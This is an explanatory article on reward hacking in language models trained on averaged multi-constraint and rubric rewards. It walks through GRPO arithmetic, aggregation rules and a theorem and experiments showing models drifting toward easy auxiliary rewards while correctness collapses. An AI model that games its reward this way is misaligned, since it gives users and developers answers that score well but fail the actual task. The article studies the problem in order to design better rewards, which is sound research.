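# Reward hacking when a model is trained on several constraints at once

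## How models are trained to follow several constraints at once

Reward hacking happens when a model in training raises its score while doing worse at the goal the score is meant to measure. When developers train language models to follow instructions with several conditions, such as a length limit, a format and a tone, they need a single score for each answer. They check each condition separately and combine the results, usually by averaging, so a model can raise its score by meeting the easy conditions and neglecting the hard ones. Most published experiments on this problem date from 2025 and 2026 and use models with 1.5 to about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with the leading companies' flagship models.

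### From an instruction to a number

A user might give a model this instruction: "Explain to a homeowner how a heat pump works. Use at most 120 words, write exactly three bullet points, mention the word 'subsidy' at least twice, and keep the tone friendly." The first sentence is the request, the task the user wants done. The second contains four constraints, each a condition on the response.

A short program, called a checker, can check three of the four constraints by counting words, counting bullets and searching for "subsidy". Friendliness is harder to compute, so developers use a judge, a second language model that reads the response and returns yes or no. Researchers often call the first kind of constraint "hard" and the second "soft", referring to how they are verified, not how difficult they are to satisfy. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and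 keywords, and a reasoning model for everything else. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a classifier trained without human labels. The classifier learned from many pairs of responses to the same instruction, one generated with a given constraint included and labelled as satisfying it, the other generated without the constraint and labelled as failing it. For each soft constraint, it returns the probability that a response satisfies it.

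A formula called the aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one number, the composite reward. The choice of formula matters. Suppose a response to the heat-pump instruction respects the word limit, the bullets and the keyword but reads coldly.

- Ren and colleagues take the plain mean over all constraints, which gives about 0.75 if the classifier is sure that the tone is wrong.
- Peng and colleagues record one verdict for all the hard constraints together (here 1) and one for all the soft ones together (here 0), and average the two, which gives 0.5.
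- Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, use only constraints that a program can check, and add up the verdicts after multiplying each by a weight. With every weight at 1, the response earns 3 and the tone does not enter at all.

These are all additive rewards, meaning averages or weighted sums of verdicts. None of the three numbers depends on whether the response explains heat pumps, because no verdict covers the request itself.

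### Training with verifiable rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it on example answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model is called a policy at this stage because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

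The scores can come from a reward model or from verification, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), compares the two. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Verification is for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on open methods for training models after their first stage, named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. About half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with checkable constraints. Such instructions suit the method well because they can be scored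 with a checker and need no reference answer.

*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward. Most later work on constraints uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO drops the extra network and instead compares responses with one another.

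One round of GRPO runs as follows. The algorithm takes a prompt and samples a group of responses from the current policy; DeepSeek used 64 per question, and Pyatkin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used 16. The reward function scores every response in the group. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. If a response's reward is above the mean, its advantage is positive and the algorithm makes each of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) more probable. If the reward is below the mean, the advantage is negative and the tokens become less probable. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the algorithm pushes the probability of a sentence that broke a constraint in the same direction as that of a sentence that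 had nothing to do with it. The algorithm limits the change by capping how much it can gain from shifting any token's probability in one round and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

A group of four responses to the heat-pump instruction illustrates the arithmetic, with the unweighted mean of the four verdicts as the reward.

| Response | Word limit | Bullets | Keyword | Tone | Reward | Advantage |
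|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

The group mean is 0.625. The four rewards differ from it by 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. The squares of these differences average 0.078, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, 0.28. Dividing each difference by 0.28 gives the last column. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which would make the advantages ±1.16 and ±0.39, with the same signs and order. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

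Response B becomes more probable although it fails the tone constraint, because the algorithm compares it with C and D and not with what the user asked for. All four responses keep to the word limit, so that constraint adds 0.25 to every reward and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.)

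Dividing by the standard deviation can also push the model harder towards a flawed response than towards a perfect one. Suppose that in a second group one response scores 0.75 and the other three score 0.50. The mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.108, so the best response gets an advantage of +1.73. This is larger than A's advantage in the first group, even though A was perfect and this response failed a constraint and beat its neighbours by only one verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the responses differ little. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would give the best response an advantage of 0.19 in this group and 0.375 in the first. The drawback, according to the textbook, is that a rare success among many failures counts for less, and such successes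 may be the ones a model most needs to learn from.

### Rubric rewards

A user who asks for medical advice usually sets no word limit, and no program can check whether the advice is sound. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a checklist for one particular prompt, and a judge checks the response against each item, called a criterion. Unlike constraints, which come from the user's instruction, criteria come from whoever wrote the rubric, and the user may never see them.

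Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics of this sort into a training reward. If criterion j has weight wⱼ and the judge's verdict cⱼ is 1 or 0, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

so that a response always scores between 0 and 1, however long its rubric. They sorted the criteria into four classes and fixed the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased a pitfall positively, as a mistake the response avoids, so that avoiding it earns credit. For a question about sudden chest pain, an essential criterion might be that the response tells the user to call an ambulance, an important one that it names the warning signs of a heart attack, an optional one that it explains why speed matters, and a pitfall that it avoids advising the user to wait. A response that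 meets all of these except the warning signs earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

Once the reward is computed, training works the same way as with a verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A verifiable reward is a special case of their formula, a rubric with one criterion of weight 1 that a program checks. The difference is that OpenAI models wrote the criteria, using reference answers to produce a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. Writing that many by hand would have cost too much.

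They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the response a single score from 1 to 10. The developer then doesn't have to tune weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge combines the criteria.

Rubrics are useful even when a task has a correct answer, because a reward for the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in mathematics where rubrics penalise spurious steps that an answer check would miss.

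### Reward hacking and specification gaming

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard informal definition of reward hacking. It occurs when the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts what the designer meant. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by switching off its camera.

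Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what training optimises. The two form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the reward that a policy earns on average. Their own example is again a cleaning robot, this time in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy pays 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns 2 from the proxy, and cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, but the true values are 2.5 and 3. The proxy prefers the worse job. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, no such reversal could occur, and the same equal payments would be safe.

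Skalse and colleagues proved that, if all policies are allowed, including random mixtures of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition of hackability is too restrictive to be useful, since almost any practical reward fails the test. The objection seems right for training practice, because a hackable pair of rewards shows that harm is possible but not whether a training run will ever reach it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to language models by treating the composite reward as the proxy and examining the policy that scores best on it, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

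Specification gaming is a broader term than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies someone else's homework, which is not reward hacking because the student is not being trained on a numerical reward. With language models, the two terms usually describe the same behaviour.

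Rewards made of several parts caused trouble before language models were trained on constraints. In 2017, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). Stacking was too hard to discover by chance, so they also rewarded the steps on the way: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1.0 for the finished stack. One agent learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. The lifting reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face, and flipping the brick raises that face. Another agent grasped the brick properly but did not stack it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Both agents collected partial credit without completing the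 task. These results come from a simulated arm and a different learning algorithm, so they don't measure how often the same thing happens in language models.

### The benchmarks

Researchers need a measure of the goal other than the training reward to show that reward hacking has occurred. Five benchmarks often serve this purpose in work on constraints and rubrics.

- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measures how well a model obeys 25 types of constraint that a program can check, over about 500 prompts.
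- IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues, measures whether that skill carries over to 58 new checkable constraints, over 300 prompts.
- FollowBench, from *FollowBench* (2023), measures how many constraints a model can handle, by adding them to an instruction one at a time, from one to five.
- ComplexBench, from *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), measures how models cope with constraints that combine in different ways, including steps in a fixed order and branches that apply only under some condition.
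- HealthBench measures the quality of answers in 5,000 health conversations, against rubrics that its developers wrote with 262 physicians, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

IFEval has two kinds of score. The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the response satisfies all of its constraints, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately, so it is never lower for a given prompt. Both have a strict version and a loose version, which strips formatting marks and opening or closing lines before checking. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the benchmarks and lists plain averaging for IFEval and a dependency-based rule for ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions contain constraints that only make sense if an earlier one holds. Peng and colleagues use a different benchmark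 that is also called IFBench, which tests whether a judge or checker can pick the better of two responses.

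## Why an average lets easy constraints pay for hard ones

Under an average, credit from an easy constraint can replace credit lost on a hard one. This follows from the formula alone, before any training. For m constraints with verdicts v₁, …, vₘ, each 1 or 0, the average is

R = (v₁ + … + vₘ) / m

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) train on this average in *MDP-GRPO*, as do Ren and colleagues. A weighted sum, such as the rubric reward of Gunjal and colleagues, multiplies each verdict by its weight before adding the results.

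If the policy satisfies constraint i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is (p₁ + … + pₘ) / m. This holds whether or not the constraints are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Raising any one of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.1/m to the expected reward, however much the model had to learn to do it. Weighting the constraints changes how much each one adds, but that amount still depends only on the weight the developer chose, not on how hard the constraint is.

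A user might give a model a news article about a planned chemical plant and ask for a short note on it for a residents' newsletter. The note must name the most serious risk in the article, explain that risk, use only lowercase letters and end with the phrase "more next week". Naming the right risk takes careful reading, while writing in lowercase takes almost none. But if the reward is the average of the four constraint scores, raising the chance of naming the right risk from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.025 to the expected reward, the same as raising the chance of correct lowercase from 0.85 to 0.95.

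*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, makes the same point about medical advice. With equal weights, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care earns as much credit as reminding the patient to drink water, which takes almost no clinical reasoning. The paper calls it compensation when a response fails a critical criterion but makes up the lost credit by satisfying easier ones. This argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training will find it. In the paper's experiment on medical advice, though, the trained model covered more of the rubric and did worse on criteria that physicians had written.

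### Two responses under six rules

Suppose the article's most serious risk is a chlorine leak. Response A warns about traffic noise instead, but it explains the noise clearly, stays in lowercase and ends with the right phrase. A judge that checks only for an explanation passes A on that constraint, so A's verdicts are (0, 1, 1, 1). Most residents would prefer response B, which names and explains the chlorine leak but uses capitals and leaves out the closing phrase, so its verdicts are (1, 1, 0, 0).

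| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of the four verdicts | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if all four verdicts are 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | the lowest verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Product | the four verdicts multiplied together | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on naming the risk | the average, but 0 if the response names the wrong risk | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dependent explanation | the average, but the explanation earns 0 if the response names the wrong risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |

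The average ranks A above B because A fails one constraint and B fails two. If the user prefers B, the average and the user's ranking are a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it.

Weighting the constraints can put B ahead of A. Both responses satisfy the explanation constraint, so B scores higher only if the weight on naming the risk exceeds the combined weight on lowercase and the closing phrase. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use, 1.0 for an essential item and 0.3 for an optional one, B wins by 1.0 to 0.6. But with two more easy formatting constraints that A satisfies and B doesn't, A wins again by 1.2 to 1.0, because enough easy constraints can together outweigh an important one whose weight is fixed.

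When every verdict is 1 or 0, the all-or-nothing reward, the minimum and the product give the same result. A's neat formatting no longer makes up for naming the wrong risk, but A, B and a blank page all earn zero. The three rules can give different rewards when a judge returns degrees of confidence. Suppose A's verdicts are (0.1, 0.9, 1, 1) and B's are (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). A's minimum is 0.1 and its product is 0.09, while B scores 0 on both, so A again scores higher. The minimum and product are sensitive to the worst failure, whichever constraint it falls on, so here B's certain miss on lowercase counts for more than A's near-certain miss on the risk.

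Of the six rules, only the gate puts B ahead, because a developer decided beforehand that naming the risk takes priority. The four verdicts don't contain that information. The drawback is that every response that names the wrong risk scores zero, regardless of how good or bad the rest is.

The dependent-explanation rule corrects a mistake in the average by denying A credit for explaining a risk the user didn't ask about, but it produces only a tie. A still gets two credits out of four, for lowercase letters and the closing phrase, because neither depends on which risk the note names. B also gets two, for the risk and its explanation. The tie depends on the number of formatting constraints. Without the closing phrase, B would lead by 2/3 to 1/3, and with one more formatting constraint that A meets and B misses, A would lead by 3/5 to 2/5. *LsrIF* (2026) applies a softer discount to instructions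 with ordered steps, in which each failed step reduces the credit for later ones without removing it. A partial discount would leave A ahead of B, because A would still earn something for explaining the wrong risk.

Some checkers measure how badly a response breaks a constraint, and averaging these graded scores gives a model another way to make up for missed constraints. Four near misses worth 0.6 each average 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 average for fully meeting two constraints and completely missing two. *ScopeIF* (2026) prevents this by giving a response that fully meets k of m constraints at least k/m and always less than (k + 1)/m, so near misses can never outweigh fully meeting one more constraint. The rule still ignores which constraints are met, so A, which meets three, scores higher than B, which meets two.

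### What a change of style earns

A policy writes many different notes, so training depends on the expected reward. Suppose the policy now writes brief notes that name the right risk with probability 0.2 and satisfy each of the other three constraints with probability 0.95. If it instead compared the article's risks at length before choosing one, it would name the right risk with probability 0.5. The longer text would contain more mistakes, so the probabilities of satisfying the lowercase and closing-phrase constraints would each fall to 0.75. The probability for the explanation would stay at 0.95.

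Under the average, the expected rewards are

before: (0.2 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.7625

after: (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.7375

The new style lowers the reward by 0.025, because the scores on the two formatting constraints fall by 0.4 in total, while the score on the risk rises by only 0.3. A policy that maximises the average should keep writing quick notes about the wrong risk.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the expected reward is the probability that all four constraints hold at once. If the verdicts are independent, that is the product of the four probabilities:

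before: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

after: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.27

When the reward is a product, the same change of style raises it by more than half. A product depends on the ratio of each new probability to the old one, while an average depends on the difference between them. Naming the right risk becomes 2.5 times as likely and each formatting constraint about 0.79 times as likely to be met, so the reward is multiplied by 2.5 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 1.56. The two formatting probabilities could each fall to about 0.60 before the change stopped raising the reward.

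If E = p₁p₂…pₘ, the rate at which E grows with pᵢ is the product of all the other probabilities. At the starting point, that rate is 0.95³, or 0.86, for naming the risk and 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.18, for lowercase. A small improvement on the risk therefore raises E 4.75 times as much as an equal improvement on lowercase. Under the average, both rates are 0.25. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the corresponding result for a rubric that gives credit for a group of criteria only when all of them hold. A criterion's rate is then its group's share of the weight multiplied by the probability that the rest of the group holds.

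Multiplying the four probabilities to get the chance that all the constraints hold assumes that they are independent, while averaging them does not. If only the separate probabilities are known, that chance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 before the change and from 0 to 0.5 after it. The low end applies to a policy whose failures never overlap, such as one that gets the formatting wrong in exactly the notes where it reasoned most carefully about the risk. With the new style, such a policy might never produce a perfect note.

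Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, offer some evidence on how well independence holds. They gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten constraints that a program could check, and compared the share of responses that satisfied every constraint with the product of the separate success rates. With ten constraints, the product was off by 0.02 on average when they measured each rate with the other nine constraints present, but by 0.34 when they measured each constraint alone, because constraints interfere with one another. In a companion test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time alongside five others.

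Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each constraint is therefore a fair approximation of the probability of meeting them all, provided those probabilities come from responses to the full instruction. But Harada and colleagues tested constraints such as keywords, length and punctuation, and left out those that depend on meaning or on earlier steps. Multiplying assumes the constraints are independent, and naming a risk and explaining it surely are not.

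The gap between the average and the product of the constraint scores grows as instructions include more constraints. If ten independent constraints each hold 90% of the time, the average score is 0.9, but all ten hold together only about 35% of the time. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports both measures, as IFEval does.

### The case for averaging

The all-or-nothing reward is uninformative when perfect responses are rare. Suppose an instruction has ten independent constraints and the policy satisfies each with probability 0.7. Only 2.8% of its responses will be perfect, and a group of 16 will contain no perfect response 63% of the time. In those groups every reward is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. Under the average, 16 responses almost never score exactly the same. (Ties do happen with fewer constraints and smaller groups. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, who train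 on averages, found identical rewards common enough early in training to change the algorithm because of them.)

Strong models also often fail to satisfy every constraint. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark that adds instructions to coding tasks, most of the advanced models tested met every requirement less than half the time when given three or more instructions.

The all-or-nothing reward also gives the policy little incentive to improve at one hard constraint while it rarely satisfies another. If the policy satisfies each of two hard constraints with probability 0.01, the gain in expected reward from improving at either is multiplied by the other's 0.01, whereas under the average it is multiplied by 1/m. The average is also less sensitive to errors in the verdicts. If a judge wrongly rejects each satisfied constraint 10% of the time, a response that satisfies all ten constraints has an expected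 reward of 0.9 under the average, but gets zero about 65% of the time under the all-or-nothing rule.

As long as every weight is positive, the average reaches 1 only when every verdict is 1, and the same is true of the other five rules in the table. If all the constraints can hold together, a model able to satisfy them all would write equally good notes under any of the six rules. The problem with the average is how it ranks responses that don't satisfy every constraint.

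Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested when partial credit helps. They attached the same two constraints from IFBench to every prompt in a dataset and used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model began with similar success rates on the two constraints, both rewards tended to work. When one constraint was noticeably easier, partial credit could teach the model only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. This is consistent with the paper's theorem that training can stall on mediocre responses. But they also report unequal pairs that the model learned quickly with partial credit and failed to learn without it, so a gap in starting difficulty suggests that averaging may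 fail but doesn't reliably predict it. The experiment also favours the all-or-nothing reward, because a model is much more likely to satisfy every constraint by chance when there are two than when there are ten.

### When the ranking of imperfect responses matters

The ranking decides what the model learns whenever perfect responses are out of reach, most often because the model's ability is limited. The policy in the newsletter example can name the right risk more often only if its formatting gets worse, and the average is higher when it keeps the formatting and names the wrong risk. A more capable model might name the right risk more often and keep its formatting, and the average would then reward the improvement as it should.

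Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the user wants a lowercase note of under 40 words that copies the article's official warning word for word, but the warning is 60 words long and contains capitals. A note that leaves out the warning satisfies two of the three constraints and scores 0.67, while a note that copies it satisfies one and scores 0.33. The average favors leaving out the warning because copying it breaks two constraints, regardless of how important the warning is. The all-or-nothing reward doesn't help, since both notes score zero. Someone has to state which constraint takes priority. Harada and colleagues and Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues both removed conflicting combinations when they built their datasets, so their results don't cover this case.

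Unreliable verdicts make compensation worse, because the hard constraints are often the ones that need a judge. Let a judge pass a failed constraint with probability f and reject a satisfied one with probability n. The expected verdict is then

p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f)

so a real improvement in p shows up in the reward only after shrinking by the factor 1 − n − f. With n = 0.1 and f = 0.3, raising the chance of naming the right risk from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the expected verdict by 0.18 instead of 0.30. A program checks the lowercase and the closing phrase exactly, so their losses count in full. The change of style now lowers the average reward by 0.055, more than twice the earlier figure.

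Those error rates are illustrative, but judges can be lenient. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to instructions with five constraints. It rated 82% of the responses fully compliant, while checking them with programs gave 57%.

### Linear sums and extreme solutions

Researchers who study optimisation with several goals make a related objection, that weighted sums tend to select extreme solutions, strong on one goal and weak on another. This is true only for certain sets of options. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine owner choosing among three sites. One yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a mixed site yields some of each but less in total.

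Suppose one specialised site yields 10 tonnes of the first mineral and none of the second, another yields the reverse, and a mixed site yields 4 tonnes of each. If the two prices per tonne add up to 1, the more expensive mineral is worth at least 0.5, so one of the specialised sites always earns at least 5, while the mixed site always earns 4. No choice of prices makes the mixed site earn the most, even if the owner would rather have it. If the mixed site yielded 6 tonnes of each, it would earn the most at equal prices. On a graph with one mineral on each axis, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two specialised sites, and (6, 6) lies above it. A weighted sum can find balanced options where the curve of best trade-offs bulges outward, but misses them where it bends inward.

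*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, reports the same weakness on curves that bend inward. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument against averaging to a language model that designs drug molecules, and describes the trade-off between drug properties as typically "strictly concave". The argument works only if "concave" here means bent inward. Mathematicians also use the word for a curve that bulges outward, and for that kind of curve the conclusion would be wrong.

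Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies can choose actions at random, the set of average results they can achieve has no inward bends. Every policy that can't improve on one objective without losing on another then maximises the weighted sum for some choice of positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, weighted sums can miss some of these policies. A mine owner who tosses a coin to choose between the specialised sites gets an average of 5 of each mineral, which is more than the mixed site yields of either.

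This result does not justify the weighted sum for language models, even though they choose their words at random, because a user reads one response, not an average of many. Suppose one policy satisfies both of two constraints in half its responses and neither in the rest, while another always satisfies exactly one, each of them half the time. Both policies satisfy each constraint with probability 0.5 and earn an average reward of 0.5, but the first gives half its users everything they asked for, and the second gives no user everything. To tell the policies apart, a reward must depend on the combination of verdicts for each response, as the all-or-nothing reward does.

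Gao and colleagues compared the average with the geometric mean, the m-th root of the product of m scores, which falls towards zero when any one score does. Their starting 7-billion-parameter model improved the required properties of a molecule, while keeping the others stable, in 33.7% of cases. Training with GRPO on the average reduced that to 24.2%, and training on the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. Part of the difference may come from units of measurement, because neither reward put the properties on a common scale, and the property with the largest numbers can dominate an average. Adding that scaling step to the geometric mean brought the figure to 48.9%, but they don't report the average with the same step.

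## How training drifts toward the easiest reward

An average can rank a neglectful response above a careful one, but that doesn't show that training will lead to neglectful responses. Li and colleagues studied GRPO training with a primary reward that is hard to earn, such as credit for correctly answering a mathematics problem, and an auxiliary reward that is easy to earn, such as credit for an answer under 200 tokens. They proved that in a simplified model GRPO ends up with the behaviour that earns the easy reward. In most of their training runs on mathematics and code, correctness collapsed.

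### Three actions and two rewards

In the simplified model, both rewards are 0 or 1, and the policy has only three possible actions for a given prompt. The null action earns nothing. The easy action, such as guessing a number straight away, always earns the auxiliary reward. The hard action, such as working through the problem, usually earns the primary reward but often misses the auxiliary one. Two numbers fix the chances of each outcome:

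- η (eta) is the compatibility of the two rewards, the chance that a response earns both.
- ρ (rho) is the primary success rate, the chance that the hard action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ (null) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ (easy) | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| a₂ (hard) | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

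If η is 0, no response can earn both rewards. If η is 1, the easy and hard actions are equally good at everything.

### The gap and the theorem

Let f(R_P, R_A) be the aggregation rule, with the primary reward written first. Li and colleagues call a rule symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1). The plain average is symmetric. The expected rewards of the two actions are

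easy: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) f(0,1)

hard: η f(1,1) + (1 − η) [ρ f(1,0) + (1 − ρ) f(0,0)]

The terms for earning both rewards cancel when one line is subtracted from the other. Replacing f(0,1) with f(1,0) then leaves

gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

The gap is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1 and the rule pays more for one reward than for none. For example, when η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the rule is the average, the easy action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the hard action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505, a gap of 0.045. The average slightly favours the easy action even though it gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the hard action.

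The theorem turns this small gap into a final outcome. It assumes a symmetric rule with f(0,0) < f(0,1) ≤ f(1,1), values of η and ρ below 1, and groups of at least two responses. If each GRPO update equals its expected value, then as the number of updates t grows,

π_t(a₁) → 1, π_t(a₀) → 0 and π_t(a₂) → 0

from any starting policy that gives all three actions some probability.

The gap in expected reward doesn't prove this by itself, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues show that raising one response's reward, with the others fixed, never lowers its advantage. They then match the outcomes of the easy and hard actions so that the two actions earn both rewards in the same cases. With outcomes matched this way, the easy action never scores below the hard one, and it scores higher whenever the hard action earns nothing. The easy action therefore has the higher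 expected advantage under any current policy, and the rest of the proof shows that this eventually leads training to favor it. The same argument applies to Dr. GRPO, which skips the division.

If ρ = 1, the gap disappears, and training ends up favoring whichever of the two actions starts out more probable. The theorem doesn't cover the all-or-nothing reward because that reward gives nothing for a single success. Both actions then have an average reward of η, so the model predicts no preference between them.

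### Why a policy can improve before it collapses

On average, each update changes an action's score inside the policy by the step size times the action's current probability times its expected advantage. If the policy rarely takes an action, that action's score therefore rises slowly at first, even if its advantage is the highest.

Li and colleagues simulated a policy that starts with probability 0.5 on the null action, 0.05 on the easy one and 0.45 on the hard one. With the rewards worked out above, the mean reward is 0.255. If the advantage is the reward minus the mean, it is 0.295 for the easy action and 0.250 for the hard one. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives 0.015 and 0.113, so the hard action's score rises more than seven times as fast as the easy one's. The null action becomes less likely, and the policy gives more correct answers.

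Once the null action's probability is close to zero, the mean reward depends almost entirely on the hard and easy actions. If the hard action has a probability of 0.9 and the easy one 0.1, the mean reward is 0.5095. The hard action's reward of 0.505 is now below the mean, so training makes it less probable. In the simulation, with groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, the easy action reached a probability of 0.99 after 10,235 updates.

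The theorem shows where this process ends but not how long it takes. In a simulation with η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and an initial probability of only 0.01 for the easy action, that action needed about a million updates to take over. A real training run may stop long before that, so a healthy curve early in training is weak evidence that the reward is safe. In an experiment from *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO.

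### When the outcome counts as hacking

The drift towards the easy action is reward hacking only if the designer would have preferred the hard one. Li and colleagues work this out for two kinds of true reward. If only the primary reward matters, the hard action is better by (1 − η)ρ, so the outcome is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the true reward is a weighted sum with weights w_P and w_A, the hard action is better by

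(1 − η)(ρ w_P − w_A)

and the outcome is hacking when ρ w_P is greater than w_A. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the earlier values of η and ρ, the hard action is truly worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19. Now suppose that a designer cares about brevity almost as much as correctness, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that ρ is 0.5. Then ρ w_P is 0.3, which is less than 0.4, and the policy that always gives short answers is the one the designer should want.

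### What happened in real training runs

Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, for 500 steps each. The primary reward was always correctness, which a program checked against a known answer in mathematics and by running tests on code. They combined it with one of four auxiliary rewards:

- Brief: the answer to a mathematics problem is under 200 tokens.
- Negative: the final answer to a mathematics problem is below zero, which is true of about 5% of the correct answers. This imitates a flaw in a grader.
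- Fast: a program finishes within 60 milliseconds.
- No-op: a program finishes within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed.

The table shows the chance that at least one of four attempts at a new problem is correct. The last column shows results with the proposed remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG).

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Average | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
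| Brief | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 |
| Brief | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| Negative | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
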